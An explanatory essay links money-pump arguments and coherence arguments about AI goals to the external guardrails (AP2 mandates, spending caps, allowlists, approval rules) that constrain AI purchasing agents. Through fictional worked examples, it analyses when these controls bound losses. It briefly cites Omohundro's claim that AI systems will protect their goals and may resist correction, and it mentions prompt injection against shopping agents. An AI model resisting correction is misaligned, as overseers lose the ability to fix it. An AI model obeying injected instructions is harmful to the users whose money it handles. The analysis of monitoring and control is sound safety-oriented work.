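# Whether an AI agent and its external guardrail count as one coherent decision-maker

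## Money pumps and what they are taken to show about AI

A money pump is a series of offers, each acceptable to an agent given its preferences, that leaves the agent paying for something it could have kept for free. Philosophers use money pumps to argue that certain patterns of preference are irrational. Writers on AI safety also use them to predict what capable AI systems will be like. They argue that inconsistent preferences cost money, so systems under pressure to perform well should lose their inconsistencies over time and end up pursuing fixed goals efficiently. Arguments of this kind are called coherence arguments.

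AI systems that handle money complicate the prediction. An AI agent is a trained model that can act, for example by placing orders or sending payments. The actions the model proposes often pass through a guardrail, which is any rule outside the model that can permit, block, replace or escalate them. A weekly spending cap, for example, can stop a loss without changing the model. Whether the model and the cap together count as one coherent decision-maker is partly a question about AI and partly an old question in decision theory, and the decision theory has to come first.

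### Preferences that run in a circle

Preferring one thing to another here means ranking it higher and so being disposed to choose it when both are on offer. This definition doesn't require feelings, so people can apply it to software. Someone who prefers tea to coffee would also pay some amount, perhaps a tiny one, to get the tea. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) makes this an explicit assumption in *Money-Pump Arguments*, because without it a person could avoid every money pump by refusing to pay for anything.

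An agent has cyclic preferences if it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such preferences can arise innocently, even though they sound perverse. Gustafsson imagines a coffee drinker with a sweet tooth who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When the taste is the same, the drinker prefers less sugar, and so prefers one lump to two and two lumps to three. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three because it is sweeter.

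In his main illustration, set in 1955, a new recruit has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). The dean also has contracts for an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The recruit prefers C to A because the salary is much higher, and pays the dean $20 to swap. The recruit also prefers B to C, because the post is more prestigious and the salary only a little lower, and pays another $20 to swap. For the same reason, the recruit prefers A to B and pays a third $20 to return to the original contract. The recruit has now spent $60, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

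The recruit has ended with a dominated outcome, which is one that is worse, by the decision-maker's own preferences, than another it could have had for certain. The professorship minus $60 is worse than the professorship. Because the outcome is judged by the decision-maker's own preferences, the critic can find fault without taking any view on which job is best.

A critic can also infer incoherence from an agent's trades, without the agent declaring a cycle of preferences. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky 2017), one of the most influential statements of the argument for AI, describes a trader called Alice who starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples, which leaves her with five apples and one orange. Whatever an orange is worth to her in apples, she would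 have done better not to trade. Nobody else has to gain from such a loss. Yudkowsky repeats an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which a person prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose, and wastes a lot of time in taxis.

An obvious objection to the dean's scheme is that the recruit should have anticipated it. Suppose the recruit knows that the dean will make exactly these three offers and reasons backwards from the last one, a method called backward induction. At the third offer, the recruit would be holding B and would pay to get A. Accepting the second offer therefore leads to A with $60 gone, while refusing it means keeping C, which the recruit prefers. The first offer is then a choice between A and C, so the recruit pays $20 for C and stops, with something better than the starting point. Gustafsson agrees that foresight defeats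 this version, but he builds others that exploit an agent with foresight. In one, the exploiter repeats an offer after a refusal, up to three offers in all. Refusing the first offer now eventually leads to B, and since the recruit prefers A to B even after paying, the recruit accepts the whole series.

A pump that relies on the exploiter's persistence goes back to Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight*. Its weak point is the assumption that the agent must still trust its own future rationality at stages it could reach only by choosing irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) set out to remove that assumption in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, and the book's "upfront" pump, which opens with the losing offer, also avoids it. Gustafsson also rejects resolute choice (settling on a plan and sticking to it) as an escape.

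Gustafsson argues that cyclic preferences are irrational because there is some possible situation in which they force an agent to pay for what it could have kept. He does not assume that such situations are likely, and he is not trying to show that cyclic preferences have bad effects in practice. This is reasonable for a theory of rationality, since whether a person is rational should not depend on whether they happen to meet someone who would exploit them. But the argument is not enough to support a forecast about machines, which depends partly on how likely such situations are.

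### Expected utility

The positive ideal on the other side of these arguments is expected utility. As Steele and Stefánsson, in *Decision Theory*, summarise the orthodox view, an agent facing uncertainty should prefer the option with the greatest expected desirability. To compute it, the agent gives every possible outcome a number, its utility, multiplies each number by the probability of that outcome under a given option, and adds up the results:

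EU(option) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Suppose, using Yudkowsky's fruit again, that an apple is worth 1, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5. Somebody offers to take one apple from the agent and toss a fair coin, giving it an orange on heads and three plums on tails. The expected utility of the bet is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, against 1 for keeping the apple, so the agent should take the bet. The units are arbitrary, so doubling every utility would produce the same choices.

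An expected-utility maximiser is a system that acts as if it were picking the option with the highest probability-weighted value on one fixed scale. It need not contain the scale or calculate the values. A system with cyclic preferences cannot be an expected-utility maximiser, because A's value would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, which is impossible.

A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern makes the connection exact. An agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

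- **Completeness.** For any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers X to Y, it still prefers X when both come mixed with the same chance of some third thing.
- **Continuity.** If Y lies between X and Z in the ranking, some gamble on X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble on them is worse.

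The theorem itself includes no claim about losses. Money pumps are a separate defence of its axioms, applied one axiom at a time. Gustafsson thinks the defence works for the first three axioms, but for continuity he offers only something close to a money pump.

This kind of consistency puts very little limit on what an agent can prefer. Yudkowsky points out that there are six strict ways to rank three pizza toppings without going in a circle. The money pump argument gives an agent a reason to stop paying for swaps that return it to the topping it started with, but it doesn't favor any of the six rankings.

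### From money pumps to the goals of AI systems

Arguments about rational choice have been applied to AI since at least Omohundro (2008), who argued that self-improving systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions and to approximate rational economic behaviour. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, still gives "coherence theorems" as one reason to expect agents to maximise expected utility. It also identifies another source of goals in reinforcement learning, the dominant way of training AI agents, which encodes an objective directly by scoring their actions with a numerical reward. Someone could therefore reject money-pump arguments and still expect AI to be goal-directed because of how it is trained.

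A careful statement of the coherence argument comes from a research group that studies the future of AI, in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021). An entity whose preferences break the axioms is liable to lose things it values. It does not follow that advanced AI must obey the axioms. What does seem to follow, on this account, is some pressure in that direction, of unknown strength. Bolder versions go further, and they lean on premises that their proponents do not always state. Written out in full, as a reconstruction, the argument runs like this:

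1. A chooser with incoherent preferences will accept offers that lead to a sure loss.
2. Real environments contain such offers, so the losses actually occur.
3. The losses cause somebody or something to change the system or replace it.
4. The part that changes is the model.
5. So capable models end up close to expected-utility maximisers with stable goals.

The first step comes from philosophers, and even that is disputed. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, denies that any theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility or else risk dominated outcomes. He also points out that philosophers conclude that rationality requires agents to satisfy the axioms, whereas AI safety writers conclude that advanced systems will satisfy them. Steps 2 to 4 have to justify the move from the first conclusion to the second.

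Step 2 is an empirical claim, and an agent loses nothing from a cycle that no one ever exploits. But it can lose money without anyone setting out to exploit it. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace 2021) describes an imaginary shopping assistant that agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week. It then accepts an upgrade to $7 a week, which adds morning classes, and then a discount of $1 a week for going only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it had at $5, though every offer was ordinary salesmanship. Grace adds that this is a loss only if the assistant really does favour better memberships and more money, and weighs the two inconsistently from one offer to the next. If it somehow favoured that exact sequence of deals, nothing would have gone wrong by its own standards.

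In the third step, AI Impacts describes a coherence force, or coherence pressure, which is the tendency of losses from inconsistent choices to cause changes that stop those losses. A system will reform itself under this pressure only if it can detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if the fault lies in the way many preferences fit together. The realistic losses must also be large enough to make the problem a priority. The system must treat those losses as a reason to become consistent, rather than infer that paying is fine because each exchange was good, and it must be able to change its own preferences. AI Impacts allows that an outside party with power over the system, such as its creators, might correct it instead, though mostly to get a system that serves their own preferences.

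Grace notes that people still give incoherent answers to the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years of whatever pressure toward coherence there has been. The paradox is a pair of choices between gambles in which the common pattern of answers fits no scale of utilities. She doesn't think this settles the matter for machines, because well-designed computers have quickly done things that took humans a very long time. (She is also the primary author of the AI Impacts page, so her assessment and the page's are not independent.) The pressure could be strong in a system that can inspect and rewrite itself and close to nothing in one that cannot.

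Step 4 gets the least attention of the five. Omohundro's version assumes it from the start because his subject is systems that redesign themselves. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), published on his own site, Self-Aware Systems, treats irrationalities as opportunities for self-improvement, so systems work to become more rational. Grace is more general and lists three routes. The agent may reform its own preferences; its designers, or a selection process that rewards success, may make it more coherent; or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. These mechanisms are quite different, but each ends with a more coherent agent in place of a less coherent one. None of them covers a case in which something else stops the losses and the agent stays as it was.

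Even if step 4 holds, the last step needs further support. Consistency alone would allow a system to settle on any goal, including a very strange one. Grace guesses that reform usually leaves a system near where it began, with less internal conflict. A buyer that wavers between trading ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on a figure such as twelve, and is unlikely to develop an unrelated goal such as riding dolphins. The claim that the goals will be stable rests on a separate claim by Omohundro, that almost all such systems will protect their utility functions from modification. Omohundro's claim is the main reason the argument worries people, since a system that protects its goals may resist attempts to correct them.

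Now suppose the recruit's bank refuses any payment to the dean after the first $20. The recruit's preferences are still cyclic and would still favour the second and third swaps, but the dean can collect no more money. An AI agent with inconsistent preferences and a well-chosen spending rule could be in much the same position. If a rule outside the model stops the losses, it is unclear whether steps 1 and 4 still hold. Step 1 concerned a chooser that accepts losing offers, and it is no longer obvious whether the chooser is the model, which would accept them, or the model together with the rule, which does not. Step 4 assumed that the way to stop losses is to change the model, but here a change to the rule stops them.

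## How mandates, allowlists and approval rules change what an agent does

We can better judge whether the recruit and the bank together are coherent if we separate what the recruit would do alone, how the bank responds, and what happens as a result. The same is true of an AI agent and its spending rules.

### A definition of the composite

Let h stand for the history so far, meaning every offer, payment and refusal up to now. The bare model is the model's own policy, considered without the guardrail. It is a function M that takes the history and returns a proposed action a:

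a = M(h)

The guardrail is a function G that takes the history and the proposal and returns a verdict. It can permit the action, block it, replace it with another action b, or refer it to an approver. The composite is the model and its guardrail taken together, described by the actions that actually take effect. It is a function C from the history to an executed action:

- If G(h, a) is "permit", then C(h) = a.
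- If G(h, a) is "block", then C(h) = no action.
- If G(h, a) is "replace with b", then C(h) = b.
- If G(h, a) is "refer", then C(h) = whatever the approver decides.

Suppose the bank allows the recruit to pay the dean $20 in total. At the dean's first offer, M proposes paying $20 for contract C, the bank permits it, and the composite pays. At the second offer, M proposes paying another $20 for contract B, but the bank blocks the payment, so the composite keeps C. The recruit wants to trade both times, and only the bank's verdict differs.

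Blocking a payment still has consequences, since it leaves the recruit with an assistant professorship. The refusal also becomes part of the history and can affect the model's next proposal. A shopping agent that is blocked from paying one seller may try another, or split the purchase into two smaller ones. Over time, the composite can therefore reach situations that the bare model never would have.

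The "refer" verdict adds another decision-maker to the composite. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines an operation called "escalate", which suspends the agent until a person, an agent with more authority or an external workflow responds. The response can be another escalation. In the notation above, the approver's habits are part of C. If the owner approves every request, the composite behaves like the bare model with a delay.

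An instruction to the model, such as "never spend more than $50", changes M because the model reads it, so it is not a guardrail in this sense. It makes a $60 purchase less likely but does not block it if the model proposes it anyway. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) makes this distinction using a policy function much like G, which takes the agent, its path so far, the proposed action and some shared state, and estimates the probability of a violation. The paper also distinguishes a check that the agent chooses to call and may skip from a check that every action must go through. Only the second kind gives the composite the form defined above.

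### Which differences between guardrails matter for money pumps

Each trade in a money pump can look unremarkable. The dean's offers, for example, are all swaps between known parties at the same small price. How a guardrail can respond depends first on whether it stores past trades.

An allowlist names the only counterparties, goods or actions that are permitted. Checking it requires no memory of earlier steps, so the result for a given payee is the same on the first payment and the hundredth. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* treats tool allowlists and role-based permissions as a special case of its policy function that ignores the path, meaning the steps already taken, and usually depends only on who is acting and the type of action. A rule about earlier steps can work only while the agent is running, because those steps don't exist before then.

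Guardrails with memory also differ in how much they store. A running total of money spent is a single number that doesn't show what the money bought. The bank would need a record of what the recruit held at each point to notice that the recruit has paid three times and is back at the original contract. Spending rules rarely need such a record, so a budget can stop a money pump without anyone recognising it.

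Spending limits can apply to each transaction, to a period or to the whole life of the permission. A limit of $20 per payment doesn't cap total spending, because it doesn't limit the number of payments. A limit of $20 a week lets an agent spend $1,040 in 52 weeks. The useful quantity is the loss bound, the most that can be lost over a stated period whatever the model proposes. A spending limit bounds only the losses it counts. Alice, the fruit trader in Yudkowsky's example, lost three apples without paying any money, so a cap in dollars would not have counted the loss.

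A guardrail's effect also depends on when it acts. Some guardrails remove options before the model chooses, and others veto the choice afterwards. Suppose a purchasing agent ranks supplier X above Y and Y above Z, but its company has approved only Y and Z. If the agent sees only the approved suppliers, it buys from Y. If it sees all three, it proposes X, the guardrail blocks the order, and the company gets nothing unless the agent tries again. The model and the approved list are the same in both cases, but the combined system behaves differently. In reinforcement learning, both kinds of guardrail are called shields. Timing matters more when preferences are cyclic. A model that prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X has no favourite among the three but a clear favourite in any pair, so a guardrail that removes one supplier also determines which of the other two the model chooses.

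Finally, a guardrail may be fixed code or a judge. Code that compares an amount with a limit always returns the same result for the same inputs and has no preferences about the outcome. A human approver, or a second AI model acting as one, has preferences, which can also be inconsistent. An approval rule sends certain proposed actions to a person or another system for consent. If that person is a head of department who shares the recruit's tastes and looks at one swap at a time, the dean's entire scheme would get through, because each swap would look like an improvement on the current contract.

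### The Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by AI agents, is a real example of these choices. It centres on the mandate, a signed authorisation that states what an agent may buy or pay, and within which limits. Google created AP2 and released version 0.2 when it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. According to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026), members from Mastercard and Visa chair the FIDO group that will develop the payment specifications. Version 0.2 was still the documented version in late August 2026, but the details may change as the core work continues at FIDO.

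AP2's documentation assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, such as a product page. It therefore treats every AI agent as a potential attacker. AP2 promises only that if the agent shops badly, the "worst-case financial and logical impacts are strictly bounded" by the constraints in the mandate.

AP2 divides the authorisation into two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent is buying, and the agent shows it to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the payment. The agent shows it to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which holds the user's means of payment, and if needed to the card network and payment processor. Each mandate can be open or closed. A closed mandate authorises one specific transaction. An open mandate contains constraints that a later closed mandate must satisfy.

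AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two modes. In the direct mode the user sees the finished basket and approves it, so every purchase goes through an approval rule. In the autonomous mode the user approves constraints in advance and leaves. The documentation's sample data, for a pair of gold trainers, can serve to illustrate the autonomous mode step by step:

1. The user gives the agent a shopping task, and the agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate. In the sample they allow one pair of a particular shoe, from one merchant, for at most $200, and they expire after an hour.
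2. A "trusted surface", meaning a screen that runs ordinary code with no AI model behind it, shows the constraints to the user. The user consents, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the mandates. They name a cryptographic key that belongs to the agent, so nobody else can use them.
3. The agent, now on its own, fills a basket. The merchant signs the resulting checkout, which comes to $199.
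4. The agent writes the two closed mandates for this checkout and signs them with its key. Cryptographic fingerprints tie each closed mandate to its open mandate, and tie the payment to the basket.
5. The credential provider checks the payment mandates against the constraints and releases a payment token. The merchant checks the checkout mandates in the same way and starts the payment, and the payment processor checks that the token covers this checkout.
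6. The processor and the merchant return signed receipts that record success or an error.

In step 1, the model helps draft its own guardrail, which takes effect only after the user approves it. The checks in step 5 must run in deterministic code, even if the merchant or credential provider otherwise uses an AI model to communicate. A constraint that the verifier doesn't recognise counts as a failure.

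AP2 uses three of the four verdicts defined earlier. A purchase that satisfies the constraints goes ahead. One that breaks them gets a final error, which is a block. If a verifier cannot determine whether a constraint holds, it returns a different error, and the agent can then bring the user back to approve the basket directly, which is a referral. A merchant that is unsure what the user wants can also insist on confirmation. AP2 has no equivalent of the fourth verdict, "replace", because verifiers cannot substitute a different purchase.

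Most of the constraints that AP2 defines need no memory:

| Constraint | What it limits | What the verifier must remember |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed merchants or payees | Who may receive the money | Nothing |
| Line items | Which goods, and how many | Nothing |
| Amount range | The size of one payment | Nothing |
| Execution date | When the payment may take place | Nothing |
| Agent recurrence | How often, and how many times, the agent may reuse the mandate | The dates and number of earlier uses |
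| Budget | The total across all uses | The amount spent so far |

The constraints in the last two rows provide much of the control when a mandate allows repeated purchases. Suppose a user permits payments of up to $200 once a month, twelve times. Without a budget, the agent could spend $2,400. A budget of $1,000 would stop it after five full payments. The budget applies to only one mandate, though, so a user who signs ten such mandates has allowed $10,000. A cap also works only if everyone reads it the same way. The documentation defines the amount range in whole cents, yet its example for that constraint gives a maximum of 100.50.

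### Who keeps the record

The shopping agent handles both kinds of mandate and receives both receipts, but the parties that check a purchase usually see only part of the history. The merchant sees the basket, the credential provider sees the payment, and a privacy rule requires the agent to reveal only the constraints each check needs. The guardrail G is in practice several smaller guardrails, each with access to its own part of the history h, and a purchase must pass all of them.

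The specification requires a running record for budgets and recurrence but does not assign it to a single party. The credential provider is the natural candidate, because it must check the payment constraints and it stores the payment receipts. There could be a gap if a mandate allowed two means of payment from separate providers, because each would have records of only its own payments unless they shared them.

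After a successful purchase, the agent also stores the mandates with the receipt and narrows the open mandate, often so far that nobody can use it again. Before it has a receipt, the agent must not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one. Otherwise an agent with permission to buy one pair of shoes could send the same open mandate to two shops at once, and both purchases would satisfy every constraint that a merchant can check on its own.

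A literal reading of this rule would also forbid the second instalment of a monthly payment, because the first would have succeeded. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, more sensibly interprets the protocol as letting each closed mandate authorise only one execution. On this reading, an open mandate may support several closed mandates if its recurrence and budget constraints allow it and every cumulative limit still holds.

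AP2's enforcement is weak because it makes the shopping agent responsible for avoiding overlapping purchases. The agent is the one party that is both expected to run on an AI model and treated as a potential attacker. Credential providers, networks and processors may reject overlapping mandates, but the specification doesn't require them to. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026), which examined AP2 before version 0.2, criticized the protocol for not requiring verifiers to record which mandates they had already accepted, even though mandates had signatures and expiry dates. Software often resends a request after a delay, so even an honest agent might have paid twice.

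As a partial remedy, the documentation lets the agent's provider keep the signing key in ordinary code. The model has to call this code as a tool, and the code checks each closed mandate before signing it. The model must also be unable to alter the receipts. The rule is then a real guardrail, even though it sits inside what AP2 calls the shopping agent. If the model could sign any mandate, the rule would be closer to a line in a prompt. The specification alone therefore does not settle the boundary between M and G, which depends on how a company builds its agent.

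### What card companies offer

AP2's sample programs simulate the payment companies and move no real money, so the protocol is better evidence of how people design these controls than of how well they work. Simpler controls were on the market by November 2026, many of them on virtual cards, which are card numbers a company can create for one agent or purpose. PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* describes corporate cards for agents, with spending limits, merchant restrictions and approval policies. Bacudo (2026), in *Corpay launches Agent Card for AI business payments*, reports that Corpay lets approved agents create virtual cards within the controls a company already uses.

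Some products combine several kinds of guardrail. Wirex, a payments company, gives its agent Navoka a separate account and card. The Paypers' *Wirex launches Navoka AI payments agent* reports that the user sets allowed merchants, spending limits, daily caps and a list of countries, and that the system checks these rules each time the agent uses the card. The agent cannot change them. Checking the allowlist needs no memory of past transactions, while the daily cap needs a running total. Any transaction outside the rules waits for approval from the user, who acts as judge.

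Sunrate, another payments company, has launched a card that uses software to judge an agent's payments. Companies can restrict the card by merchant category, amount, currency, geography and period of validity. According to The Paypers' *Sunrate launches Agentic Card for AI agents*, an AI system then monitors spending against the rules and risk thresholds, approves compliant payments, flags or blocks exceptions and sends riskier ones to a person. These accounts of the companies' launches include no tests of how the controls perform against an agent that keeps making bad proposals.

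Banks and card networks add rules of their own. JPMorgan Chase blocks AI agents from shopping with its customers' credit cards when customers hand over their card details, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). Visa permits such payments but, according to a legal alert on Mondaq, requires the company that provides the agent to register with the network, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that reflect what the user delegated, and keep records.

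A card's spending limit does not capture everything the user delegated. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) gives the example of a company that approves the renewal of a contract with a named supplier. The agent finds a cheaper quote from a different seller. If it accepts, it stays within the limit but exceeds its authority, because the company never approved that seller.

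A list of allowed payees would catch that purchase, provided that somebody had put the supplier's name on it and the party doing the check could see it. On ordinary card payments that party usually lacks this information, because merchants, card issuers and networks do not currently share details of what the consumer authorised the agent to do as a matter of routine (PYMNTS, *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*, 2026). EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for payment cards, has published a draft framework for card payments by agents, partly to give the parties access to that information.

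Better information would not help an agent meet wishes that the user never expressed. The legal alert on Mondaq gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight that fully complies with the traveller's instructions but leaves only one hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. The fare, airline and dates could satisfy every constraint in a mandate, and the ticket would still be useless to the traveller.

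## Running a money pump against model and guardrail together

Payment controls limit what an owner can lose, but their effect on a model with inconsistent preferences is less clear. Suppose a trading agent runs on a model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It starts with A and will pay $20 for any swap to something it prefers. It is also short-sighted, meaning that it judges each offer as if no other would follow. A seller offers it C for A, then B for C, then A for B, and keeps repeating this sequence, as the dean did with the three contracts. This agent is fictional, as are the other agents and prices in the worked examples below. The examples illustrate the logic and are not evidence about real systems.

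### One pump, six rules

| Rule | Swaps that go through | Loss | Final holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | All | $60 per circuit, without limit | Depends on when the seller stops |
| $100 total cap | 5 | $100 | B |
| $100 monthly cap | 5 a month | $1,200 a year | A at the end of the year |
| Approval above $25 | All | $60 per circuit, without limit | Depends on when the seller stops |
| Allowlist without C | None | $0 | A |
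| Ban on reacquiring anything given up | 2 | $40 | B |

No swap costs more than $25, so none requires approval. The monthly cap does trigger, but it still allows sixty swaps a year, or twenty full circuits. At the end of the year the composite holds A, as it did at the start, and has spent $1,200.

The allowlist works because the seller's opening offer is C, which isn't on the list. But it also prevents the model from getting C, which the model prefers to A and would have paid $20 for.

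The ban on reacquiring prevents this kind of pump from completing its circuit, because the last trade has to return something the victim used to own. But the ban acts too late to prevent a loss. The model swaps A for C and C for B before the rule blocks a trade. The composite ends up with B and $40 less, which is a dominated outcome because it could have kept A, which the model prefers to B. By the model's own preferences, finishing the circuit would have been better than stopping at B, because the model would have paid another $20 to get back to A.

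A total cap has the same problem, and how bad it is depends on when the money runs out. With a cap of $20, the composite buys C and stops, and the model prefers C at that price to A. With a cap of $40, it ends up with B. With a cap of $60, it ends up back with A, having spent $60. Any cap that allows a second swap leads this composite to a dominated outcome, where it holds something it could have had for less. A company that wants its agent to buy things will rarely set a cap low enough to prevent this.

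Rules can also affect a model without blocking anything, if the model has foresight and knows about them. Suppose the seller will make only three offers. With no rule, the model buys C for $20 and stops, as the recruit with foresight did. With the ban on reacquiring, it couldn't swap back to A, so if it bought C, it would go on to B and stay there. It prefers A to B, so it refuses C at the outset. The composite loses no money, but it misses a purchase that the model would have made without the rule.

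### Which cycles survive

There is a general result for guardrails that have no memory and can only permit or block single trades. Draw each option as a point, and draw an arrow from X to Y if the model, when it holds X, would accept Y at the price on offer. A cycle that a seller can exploit is then a closed loop of arrows. Let E be the set of all the model's arrows and P the set of trades that the guardrail permits. The composite's arrows are those in both sets:

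E(composite) = E ∩ P

If the model's choice depends only on what it holds and what is on offer, and the guardrail always gives the same verdict on the same trade, then the loops that survive are exactly those in which the guardrail permits every trade.

If the guardrail permits every trade in a loop, the seller can offer the trades in order and the model will accept each one. The model and guardrail together then return to their starting point with less money. Neither the model's choices nor the guardrail's verdicts depend on what has happened before, so the seller can repeat the loop.

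Conversely, if the composite goes round a loop, the guardrail must have permitted every trade in it. The model must also have proposed every trade, because a guardrail that can only permit or block cannot make trades of its own. The loop was therefore already among the model's arrows.

One blocked trade is therefore enough to break a loop, but the outcome depends on which trade the guardrail blocks. If it blocks the swap from A to C, the composite keeps A. If it blocks C to B, the composite pays $20 and ends up with C. If it blocks B to A, the composite pays $40 and ends up with B, which is the dominated outcome that the ban on reacquiring produced. A guardrail can therefore remove every loop and still leave the composite worse off than if it had never traded.

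Removing the loops at least limits the loss. With n options and no loops, the composite can make at most n − 1 swaps before it has no arrows left to follow. At $20 a swap, it can lose at most $20 × (n − 1), or $40 for three options. If even one loop remains, the loss has no limit. The limit also assumes a fixed set of options. A seller who can relabel A as a new product can add options to the graph, so an allowlist is safer here than a list of forbidden goods.

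Economists use a similar graph to measure how inconsistent real shoppers are. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, draws each shopping trip as a point. An arrow from one trip to another passes if the shopper could have afforded the second trip's basket at the first trip's prices. A loop is inconsistent only if every arrow passes and at least one basket was strictly cheaper than what the shopper bought. In Kader's worked example, the loop from trip 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1 is inconsistent, and someone could exploit it to extract 7 of the 35 units of money spent, or 20%. The loop in the opposite direction doesn't qualify, even though two of its arrows pass, because basket 3 would have cost 4 more than the shopper spent on trip 1.

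Permission plays the same role in the guardrail's graph as affordability does in Kader's, but a missing arrow means something different. If a shopper could not afford a basket, their choice does not show whether they would have preferred it. When the guardrail blocks a trade, the model still has the preference and will propose the trade again if somebody relaxes the rule.

A designer who wanted to remove every loop could not list them all. Kader calculates that 25 observations allow about 1.18 trillion loops of length ten alone. Ordinary software can quickly check whether a graph contains any loop, but it needs the model's arrows, which the designer may not know. The owner can avoid this problem by ranking the options and permitting only swaps that move up the ranking. The owner's ranking then ensures consistency whatever the model prefers, because every loop includes at least one downward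 swap, which is blocked.

A total cap falls outside the result because enforcing it requires a memory of earlier steps. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gives a general account of such rules. It models monitors that watch a program step by step and halt the program when it is about to break a rule. Each monitor is an automaton, a machine that moves between states as it reads the program's steps. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The automaton for this rule needs two states, one for before the program reads the file and one for after.

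In the same terms, an allowlist needs one state, while a $100 cap on $20 swaps needs six, one for each multiple of $20 from $0 to $100. While enough money remains, the cap permits every swap, so a seller can still exploit every cycle in the model's preferences. Once the money runs out, the cap blocks every paid swap, including the ones the owner would have wanted. The cap therefore limits the loss without removing any cycle, and topping up the budget restarts the pump. Even a cap smaller than the cost of one trip around the cycle doesn't remove it, because a seller could lower the price of each swap to a cent.

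Schneider also proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only rules whose violation can be detected at a definite point in the run. A monitor cannot use information about what the program will do next or what it might have done instead. It can enforce "Never spend more than $100." "Never end up with a dominated outcome" is harder, because a composite that holds B and is $40 down might be about to receive an excellent offer. A monitor that has to guarantee a good outcome at every point cannot wait to see whether that offer arrives. It could compare each swap with the options turned down earlier, but only if it had access to the model's preferences as well as its trades.

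### A pump that takes a single payment

A model with cyclic preferences can lose money without trading in circles. The Upfront Money Pump in *Money-Pump Arguments* takes one payment from an agent that knows every offer in advance. The agent starts with A, and accepting any offer ends the series. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz set out the offers, which look like this if the payment is $20.

1. Pay $20 and keep A.
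2. If the agent refuses, swap A for B at no charge.
3. If it refuses again, swap A for C at no charge.

The agent could refuse all three offers and keep A for free. But suppose it reasons backwards and prefers A minus $20 to B. If it reached the offer of C, it would accept, because it prefers C to A. So when it is offered B, it is really choosing between B and C, and it would take B. The first choice is then between A minus $20 and B, so it pays the $20.

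Unlike the pump with repeated offers, this one works even if the agent would stop trusting itself after an irrational choice. Suppose that refusing to pay the $20 were rational. The agent would still trust itself when offered B, and it would accept B because turning it down would only get it C. But the agent prefers A minus $20 to B, so refusing to pay would not be rational after all.

The ruinous version opens with an offer to keep A for $1,000,000.02. If the agent refuses, it can have B for $1,000,000.01, then C for $1,000,000.00, then A for $999,999.99, and so on down to C for one cent. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz assume that a one-cent difference in price never changes the agent's preferences, however high the prices are. At the last offer, the agent would rather buy C for one cent than keep A for free. One step earlier, it would rather buy B for two cents than C for one, and before that,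 A for three cents than B for two. Reasoning backward in this way through more than 100 million offers, the agent accepts the first one and pays over a million dollars to keep something it already has.

A ban on repeat trades would not block either version, because each involves only one trade. A ban on reacquiring items would not block them either, because the agent never gives up A.

A cap limits the loss but does not prevent it. Suppose the agent has a $100 cap, and the seller treats a blocked payment as a refusal and moves on to the next offer. In the ruinous version, the guardrail blocks every price above $100, and the composite accepts the first offer that gets through, which is C for $100. A seller who knew about the cap could open with A for $99.99 and take nearly the whole budget while giving nothing in return.

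The rule requiring approval above $25 does better here than it did against the repeated swaps. The million-dollar offer now goes to a person, who will presumably refuse it. The seller can take at most $25 without approval, because the first acceptance ends the series. But an approver with the same cyclic preferences and foresight would allow the payment, because paying at the opening offer does seem rational given those preferences, as Gustafsson points out in *Money-Pump Arguments*.

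An allowlist without C prevents the $20 payment only if the model accounts for the allowlist when planning. If it does, it predicts that it could never get C, so it would refuse B to keep A and has no reason to pay $20 at the start. If it doesn't, it expects to take C at the end, so it pays the $20 to avoid ending up with B. The allowlist then blocks nothing, because the model never proposes the forbidden swap. The result about surviving loops doesn't apply here because it assumed a model that evaluates each offer separately.

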